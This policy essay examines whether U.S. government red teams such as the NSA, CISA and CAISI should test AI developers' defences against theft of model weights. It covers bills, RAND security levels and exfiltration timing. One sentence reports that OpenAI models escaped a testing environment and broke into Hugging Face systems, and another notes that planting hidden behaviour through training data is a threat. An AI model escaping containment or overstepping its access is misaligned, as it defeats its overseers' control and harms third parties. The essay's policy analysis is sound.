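In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, does much of this work. NIST (2026) reported in May that developers often give it versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, and that new agreements support testing in classified settings. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had also tested one of its products, ChatGPT Agent, and found two flaws that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. That test did not cover the network where OpenAI keeps its model weights. Like CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute concentrates on models and their safeguards.

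In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 expanded the NSA's role by telling it and other agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Developers can choose to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing. The White House finished the voluntary framework in August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all the models", but his remarks did not establish that companies had begun providing any under the program (Defense One, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

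A separate order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), comes closer to testing developers' own security. It gave the NSA and several departments 120 days, or until about October 2026, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. The partnerships may include vetting staff, securing data centers and "joint AI red-team exercises". The last phrase is ambiguous because AI companies also use "red-teaming" to mean trying to make a model misbehave.

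*NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on December 8 the NSA said it was working with AI companies to defend against foreign intelligence services. The statement did not mention test attacks on the companies' networks. The NSA may have carried out such tests in secret, but there was no public account of one by early December 2026.

A voluntary test would probably not need a new law, because CISA already tests infrastructure operators that ask, and an AI developer could probably ask too. A compulsory test would be much harder to arrange. Lawfare found it hard to assess whether the president could legally require even model vetting.

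### RAND's security levels

Much of the debate uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND. Each level describes the attackers a developer should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
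| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

RAND's attacker categories, OC1 to OC5, sort attackers by skill, as the Pentagon's threat tiers do. RAND's security levels describe the defense, and each matches an attacker category, with SL4 matching OC4. A list of safeguards is therefore weak evidence that a company has reached SL4. If a red team with OC4 skills repeatedly failed to break in, that would be much better evidence.

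Writers were still using the scale in 2026, and some had extended it to testing. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), companies can generally buy red-team tests that imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, but no commercial service can fully simulate OC5. The paper proposes detailed specifications for tests at the top levels, which do not yet exist. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies may eventually need help from their country's intelligence agencies to reach the upper end of SL4 and SL5.

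Congress chose a different standard for the Pentagon's AI suppliers. The strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of "national security systems", a legal category that includes military command systems and weapons. Red teams have broken into many such systems, so a supplier could meet this standard and still be vulnerable to a foreign state.

### Laws and bills

| Measure | Status | What it would do for developers' security |
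|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 defense law, section 6601 | Enacted December 2025 | The NSA must write guidance on protecting AI from theft by foreign states |
| Fiscal 2026 defense law, section 1513 | Enacted December 2025 | The Pentagon must set security requirements for its AI contractors |
| FRONTIER Act | Drafted July 2026 | Large developers would hire outside auditors every year |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Introduced 2026 | Developers would give the NSA their weights before release |
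| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Introduced June 2026 | Pentagon AI contractors would report thefts of weights within 72 hours |

Neither section 6601 nor section 1513 of the FY2026 defense law orders a red-team test. Under section 6601, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), the NSA must look for vulnerabilities in advanced AI but can work with companies only if they agree. Section 1513 has more force because the Pentagon must write its requirements into procurement rules. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the requirements cover the weights, source code and training data of AI systems that the department acquires. A developer's newest model could be the one a spy wants most, but the requirements may not cover it if the department has not bought it.

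The Pentagon could add a right to test to these contracts, but its experience with cloud providers suggests that a contract term alone may not be enough to give a red team access.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would require large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect their model weights. Each year an outside auditor would check whether the developer was following its framework. This check resembles a federal compliance audit more than a red-team test. An auditor could attack the controls, but the clause on yearly audits requires only "generally accepted" auditing methods. For the largest developers, a separately licensed organization would also judge whether the framework was adequate.

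The developer would choose and pay the auditor for its yearly audit, though neither could have a financial interest in the other. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that GAO would report every year on whether the auditors remained independent.

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would require contractors to report credible evidence of "material vulnerabilities" to theft of their model weights, as well as actual thefts. If a red team found a way to reach the weights, the contractor might have to report it within 72 hours, and the Pentagon would then have to notify Congress. That could speed up repairs, but it could also discourage companies from hiring good red teams.

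Anthropic proposed a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute criticized an OpenAI proposal from the previous week for defining measurement methods and the institutions that would assess developers much less clearly than its other parts.

### The threat from foreign states

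The case for government tests depends partly on whether foreign states are trying to steal from AI developers. The NSA said in its December statement that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people". The NSA is in a good position to know, but it gave no examples, and a serious threat would justify a larger role for the agency.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. This is only slightly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the victim may never notice. The attackers who stole OPM's records seem to have chosen their targets for the data those targets held, and by that standard a leading AI developer is a very likely target.

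A state might also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. NSPM-11 names malicious distillation as a threat, but an attack on the company's internal network would not test the defenses against it, because the distiller can pose as an ordinary customer.

### Developers' own checks

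The government's experience is a good reason to doubt an organization that says its own systems are secure. Many weapons officials believed the controls they had applied made their systems secure, and the Interior Department's software failed to block any of more than 100 attempted thefts. But this is indirect evidence about AI companies, which have more money to spend on security than most agencies and can afford to hire the experienced testers that the military has been losing.

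The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some AI developers had promised to protect their weights from cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others had made no public security commitments. RAND identified competitive pressure as one limit on voluntary commitments. A company that restricts access to its weights may slow its own researchers while its rivals continue at the same pace.

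*AI Security Priorities* warns that organizations often give red teams too few resources, restrict what they can attack, or have no way to enforce repairs. Pentagon red teams have had all three problems, so putting the government in charge of testing would not automatically solve them.

The government's clearest advantage is that it has more access to classified intelligence about attackers than AI companies do. It could share some of this intelligence without sending its own hackers to test the companies. NSPM-11 allows such sharing, and the Secure A.I. Development Act would start a pilot program for it lasting at least three years, according to *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), by the policy tracker PRIA. Private testers could then use the intelligence, as they already do when they test British banks. The weaknesses in self-assessment are therefore a strong argument for independent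 tests, but a weaker one for having government employees run them.

### How well government teams can imitate a spy agency

The case for government testing is weakest when it comes to imitating advanced nation states. In fiscal 2019, DOT&E judged that none of the Pentagon's certified red teams could routinely do this, and the teams lost many experienced people in the following years. They would therefore struggle to imitate the same attackers that commercial services fail to imitate well. The NSA's foreign-intelligence hackers probably come closest to that skill level, but they have other work to do, and a certified red team is not a substitute for them.

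Testing AI developers also requires unusual skills. *AI Integrity* notes that ordinary red teams are good at breaking into infrastructure but usually lack expertise in attacks on machine learning, such as tampering with training data. Machine-learning specialists, in turn, may not know how a state's hackers operate. A good test would need a team with both kinds of expertise, which the Pentagon's red-team certification was not designed to produce.

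However, a red team can be useful without matching the best foreign hackers. Testers have got into weapon systems using default passwords and taken over networks using credentials found in old files. If a moderately skilled team could reach a developer's model weights this way, a foreign state very probably could too, but the team's failure would be weak evidence that a state would also fail. Testing is therefore much better suited to finding serious weaknesses than to certifying that a company can withstand a leading state.

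### Whether developers would make repairs

A test improves security only if someone acts on the results, and government organizations have a mixed record of doing so. One weapons program had fixed 1 of 20 known vulnerabilities when testers returned, while a major command took no more than 60 days to fix everything that could have affected its missions.

AI developers control most of their own software and can update it much faster than the military can update an aircraft, so the better comparison may be the Hack the Pentagon websites, where officials fixed most flaws within two days. But some weaknesses exist because they make work easier. Taking away hundreds of researchers' access to a model could slow development of the next one, and managers might accept the risk instead, as managers at the infrastructure operator did with outdated server software. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to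 weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development when it writes its requirements.

A company that volunteers for a test can ignore the findings. To prevent this, it could agree in advance to a second attack on the repaired controls, the standard that the Interior Department's inspector general set after the data-theft test. *AI Integrity* also expresses hope that the exercises would create momentum for reform. Eligible Receiver helped create such momentum in 1997, though a real intrusion soon afterward also contributed.

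### A large file that someone can copy

Military tests often measure whether a unit can keep operating during an attack and how quickly it recovers. Recovery is much less useful after someone steals a model's weights, because the developer cannot get the copy back, so defenders have to stop the intruder before the copying finishes.

The size of a model's weights can help defenders, because a larger file takes longer to steal. If the weights took up two terabytes, for example, the time needed to send them out would depend on how fast the intruder could transmit data without being blocked.

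| Transmission speed | Time to copy two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

At the fastest speed, defenders could stop the theft if they reacted as quickly as those at the water utility CISA tested, who responded to phishing in 2 to 20 minutes. At 10 megabits per second, the attackers who spent three weeks in a civilian agency in 2024 would have had just enough time to steal the weights. At 1 megabit per second, even the SILENTSHIELD test, which lasted almost five months, would have been too short. Limiting outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights is a very useful defense, but only if someone notices the intruder in the extra time. Such a limit would not stop an employee from carrying the file out on a disk.

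This also makes success easier to define than in a military exercise. The developer could put a dummy file of the same size beside the real weights, and the red team could try to copy it. The test would measure how much of the file the red team got out and how long the defenders took to notice. The Interior Department's testers used fictitious personal records in a similar way.

Some of a developer's other secrets are so small that no limit on traffic would protect them. A description of a better training method might fit in a few pages. An attacker could also tamper with a model without copying anything, for example by planting a hidden behavior through the training data. A red team that only tried to steal the weights would miss both problems.

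### Constant change and broad access

Test results go out of date faster at an AI company than on a ship because developers often change their software and add computers. Any of these changes can open a new route to the weights. IFP, a policy research group, notes that a leading developer's code can run to billions of lines. It recommends that the NSA and CISA develop better methods for auditing that code and share those methods with the companies.

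The Navy's test agency may skip a retest when a program has made no relevant change, but an AI developer would rarely qualify for this exception. Year-round red teaming, like that of the Pentagon's persistent teams, would suit a developer better than one large annual exercise, but it would cost more and need the company's trust for longer. The company could start with a cooperative assessment to find and fix the obvious faults.

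Researchers also need access to models to improve them. One weapon in GAO's 2018 report kept out remote users but not insiders, and a developer with similar defenses would have a serious problem, because a foreign intelligence service could recruit an employee or steal a login. A red team can use an employee's account to see what an attacker could reach with it, but it can't ethically test whether staff would give in to bribes or threats against their families. The vetting help in NSPM-11 is therefore a useful addition to red-team tests.

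### Attackers and defenders with AI

AI can make red teams faster. Defense One reported that current and former officials had told *The New York Times* that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, to test the defenses of US military networks. Foreign attackers can use AI too, so a test with older tools could make a company look safer than it is.

Developers may benefit even more, because they can use their newest models before anyone else. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* reports that companies already use models to test networks and find software flaws. A developer could search its own systems continuously, which no government team has the staff to do. This strengthens the case for self-testing, but the developer would still have to read the alerts and fix the flaws.

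Government testers who rely on AI developers' models depend on the companies they may have to test. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during a dispute over export controls. A testing program would be more robust if it used models from several developers.

An AI model can also be the intruder, a threat that older tests did not cover. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Representative Ted Lieu's office, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

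### Giving the state access to secrets

A red team that took over an AI company's network could read unreleased research and perhaps customers' private conversations. The company might reasonably worry about what else the government would do with that access. At least one developer already has poor relations with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Defense One reported that the department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen certain limits on military use of its models, and that Anthropic sued.

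The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both breaks into foreign networks and helps protect American ones. If its testers found an unknown flaw in widely used software, the agency might want to keep it secret for its own operations. Before the test, a company should therefore get the NSA to promise to tell it about every flaw the testers use.

Other precautions could reduce the risk. The team could stop once it had copied the dummy file. Company staff could watch the team's activity and cut off its access if it opened customers' data. CISA or an accredited private firm could carry out the attack instead of the NSA. Executive Order 14409 calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms when developers share models, and similar terms could cover a network test. These measures would protect the weights fairly well, but the testers would still see some internal messages and code.

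The Secure A.I. Development Act would give the government much more than a red-team test, which would not require a company to hand over its weights. Under the act, developers would have to give the NSA their weights at least 21 days before release or, after a week's notice, face fines of at least $100,000 a day. That would create a second copy for spies to steal, and the NSA has lost secrets before, including hacking tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers published in 2016 and 2017.

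### Too few testers

A skilled tester who spends three months at an AI company is unavailable to a military command or a civilian agency during that time. If five developers each had one long test a year, the work would nearly match the six persistent operations that DOT&E listed for fiscal 2025. That would demand a lot from a small group of people, though a few companies would be easier to cover than the hundreds of weapons and networks that also need testing.

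More money could help. A House bill would give CAISI $300 million over three years and let it pay experts more than normal government salaries, according to Cybersecurity Dive. AI could also take over some of the routine work. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes that CISA and the NSA try using AI to expand penetration testing and red-teaming on federal networks. If that worked, it might free some staff to test AI companies, but the agencies would probably have good reasons to use them on government networks first.

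Private testers could handle the attacks they already know how to imitate, so that government specialists can focus on the most advanced ones. This seems a better use of the specialists' limited time than repeating tests a company could buy.

### False confidence and secrecy

Even a series of failed attacks would not rule out a high breach rate, but a company could cite a single failed attack as proof that its models were safe from foreign spies. *AI Security Priorities* warns that weak red-teaming can create a false sense of security. A certificate with a simple "pass" could therefore do harm if it persuaded a company or a regulator to relax. A report on what the team tried, how skilled it was and which systems were off limits would be much harder to misuse.

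Recent policy makes a public report of this kind unlikely. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the August framework for testing models. Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complained that the NSA would label models with a benchmark "you can’t see or contest". *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the situation to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA replied that it was not slowing the technology down.

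Secrecy is easier to justify for a network test than for a test of a model, because a spy could use the results to get in. CISA handles this by publishing the attack but not the victim's name. That would work less well for AI developers, since readers could often guess which of a few leading companies an account described. The government could instead wait until testers had confirmed the repairs, then publish how skilled the team was, how long the test lasted, how much of the dummy file the team copied and when the defenders noticed.
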